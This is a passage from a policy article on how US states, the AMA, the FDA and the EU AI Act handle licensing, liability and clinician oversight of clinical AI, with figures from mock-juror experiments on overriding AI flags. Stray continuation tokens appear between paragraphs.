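Utah already lets one AI system act for patients under an agreement of this kind. In January 2026 it announced a trial in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for people with long-term conditions but can't start them on a new drug. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software worked alone. By the draft's definition, such a review counts only if it comes before the patient gets the prescription and the doctor has time to do it properly.

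Renewing prescriptions is a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may come to harm while waiting for an appointment. But agreement with doctors is a poor measure of the software's safety. If doctors would approve 98 of every 100 requests, software that approved everything would agree with them 98% of the time and still renew the two prescriptions it should not have. A useful evaluation would report how many such requests the software caught, and what happened to the people whose prescriptions it renewed.

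In California, AB 1979 would probably make the same service illegal, since prescribing requires a licence.

### Whether to license AI as a provider

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, wants states to give AI companies a licence of their own. The institute published version 2.1 of its model bill in September, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes it. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed.

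Under the model bill, a company could get a two-year provisional licence to provide clinical services through AI, including AI that diagnoses and prescribes without a person supervising each case. It would get a full licence once it performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide on a provisional application within 90 days, the company would automatically get the provisional licence on the basis of its own sworn statement. Any rule that materially restricted what AI providers may do would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor.

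There is a reasonable argument for this. If an AI is better than the doctor checking it, the check can make care worse as well as slower, and patients who cannot get an appointment may have no doctor at all. Judging an AI by its results is also fairer than banning it because it is not human. But the model bill would let companies start treating patients before anyone outside the company had confirmed those results. An understaffed state office could license a dangerous system by missing a deadline. The Utah draft does not count an arrangement in which an AI's output goes ahead unless someone stops it, but the Cicero bill would grant licences that way.

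The model bill would also cap some damages for companies in a state trial programme. Each company would name a doctor as medical director, who would not automatically be liable for the AI's outputs. Shielding the doctor is defensible if the doctor never sees the cases. Capping damages is harder to justify, because it weakens the company's reason to prevent errors while the bill removes the clinician who might have caught them.

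On 13 October, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for AI that takes over clinical functions. Under the framework, AI can earn clinical authority "through evidence" and must demonstrate its performance to keep it. The framework uses "licensure" to mean permission to operate in a defined clinical role, not a licence to practise medicine. An AI could therefore be allowed to renew blood pressure drugs but not to treat chest pain.

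In a paper on liability two weeks later, the AMA proposed dividing responsibility according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would be responsible for the design, health systems for where and how they use the AI, and doctors for the judgement they can "meaningfully exercise". By that principle, a doctor who has 96 seconds per prescription should bear less of the blame than the hospital that set the pace, and a nurse whom the hospital forbids to override an alert should bear very little. This principle is close to what AB 2575's supporters wanted, although California's medical association had opposed the bill.

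### What mock jurors think of overriding an AI

Jurors may treat overriding an AI as evidence of carelessness, whatever hospitals promise their staff. Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University tested this in two experiments, which Nonalgorithmic summarises in its article on Utah. In the first, 652 adults read about a patient who was suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed. In the second, the researchers varied how the radiologist had worked with the AI.

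| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| First experiment: no AI | 56.3% |
| First experiment: an AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| First experiment: they also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms | 48.8% |
| Second experiment: the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI's flag | About 75% |
| Second experiment: the radiologist also read the scan before the flag | 53% |

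The radiologist in the first experiment missed the bleed in every version, but the share of participants who blamed the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher when an AI had flagged it. On a jury of 12, about nine people would start on the patient's side instead of about seven, and nine are enough for a verdict in a California civil case. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so the difference in verdicts could be smaller or larger. Most malpractice claims end before trial, but lawyers settle them partly by guessing what a jury would do.

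This makes overriding the algorithm legally risky, and hospital policy cannot remove that risk. Patients rarely sue when a doctor responds to a false alarm by ordering another scan or asking a colleague to look. But if a doctor dismisses a correct flag, there is a record that the computer detected the bleed and the doctor ignored it. AB 2575 would not have changed this either, because it dealt with punishment by employers and let defendants argue that the clinician was partly at fault.

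Radiologists may be right to give way to an AI flag even when they think it is probably false, because a missed bleed is far worse than a second look at a scan. But the legal risk gives them a reason to give way whether the AI is usually right or usually wrong. If doctors deferred for legal protection to a tool as prone to false alarms as Epic's first sepsis model, many patients would get tests and drugs they did not need.

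Telling jurors about false alarms removed the AI's effect, and the remaining difference between 48.8% and 56.3% could be chance. The jurors may even have been too lenient, because people may hear "half are false alarms" and think the AI is no better than a coin toss. If half of an AI's flags are correct, a flagged scan has a 50% chance of showing a bleed, which is a strong reason to look again.

A doctor can use this defence only if someone has measured the false alarm rate and can produce it in court. That may become harder because, from 28 December, a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how developers built their predictive tools and how well the tools perform. Utah's draft would instead require hospitals to obtain that information before they use a tool.

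The second experiment supports having doctors form their own view first. Reading the scan before as well as after seeing the flag lowered the share of jurors who blamed the radiologist by about 22 percentage points. Jurors may have been impressed by the second reading rather than the order, so a doctor who read the scan twice after seeing the flag might do just as well. Either way, a hospital that wants its radiologists to have this protection must give them time for the extra reading.

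### Federal and European rules

US and EU rules for the makers of medical AI also depend on the clinician's ability to disagree. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many kinds of medical software as devices, but a 2016 law exempts some decision support systems. To qualify, the software must let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations for themselves, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. It also must not analyse medical images. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The agency doubts that clinicians can do this review when a decision is urgent, so software for emergencies is less likely to qualify.

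The exemption depends on what the maker designs the software to do, so a tool that explains its advice clearly could qualify even if a hospital gives its doctors no time to read the explanations.

The EU's AI Act deals with this more directly. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rules will cover AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, but do not apply to those devices yet. Once they do, a hospital could hardly defend an AI-driven hard stop that nobody can release. It could probably still let only a senior doctor release the stop, so a nurse at the bedside would have to phone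 the doctor.
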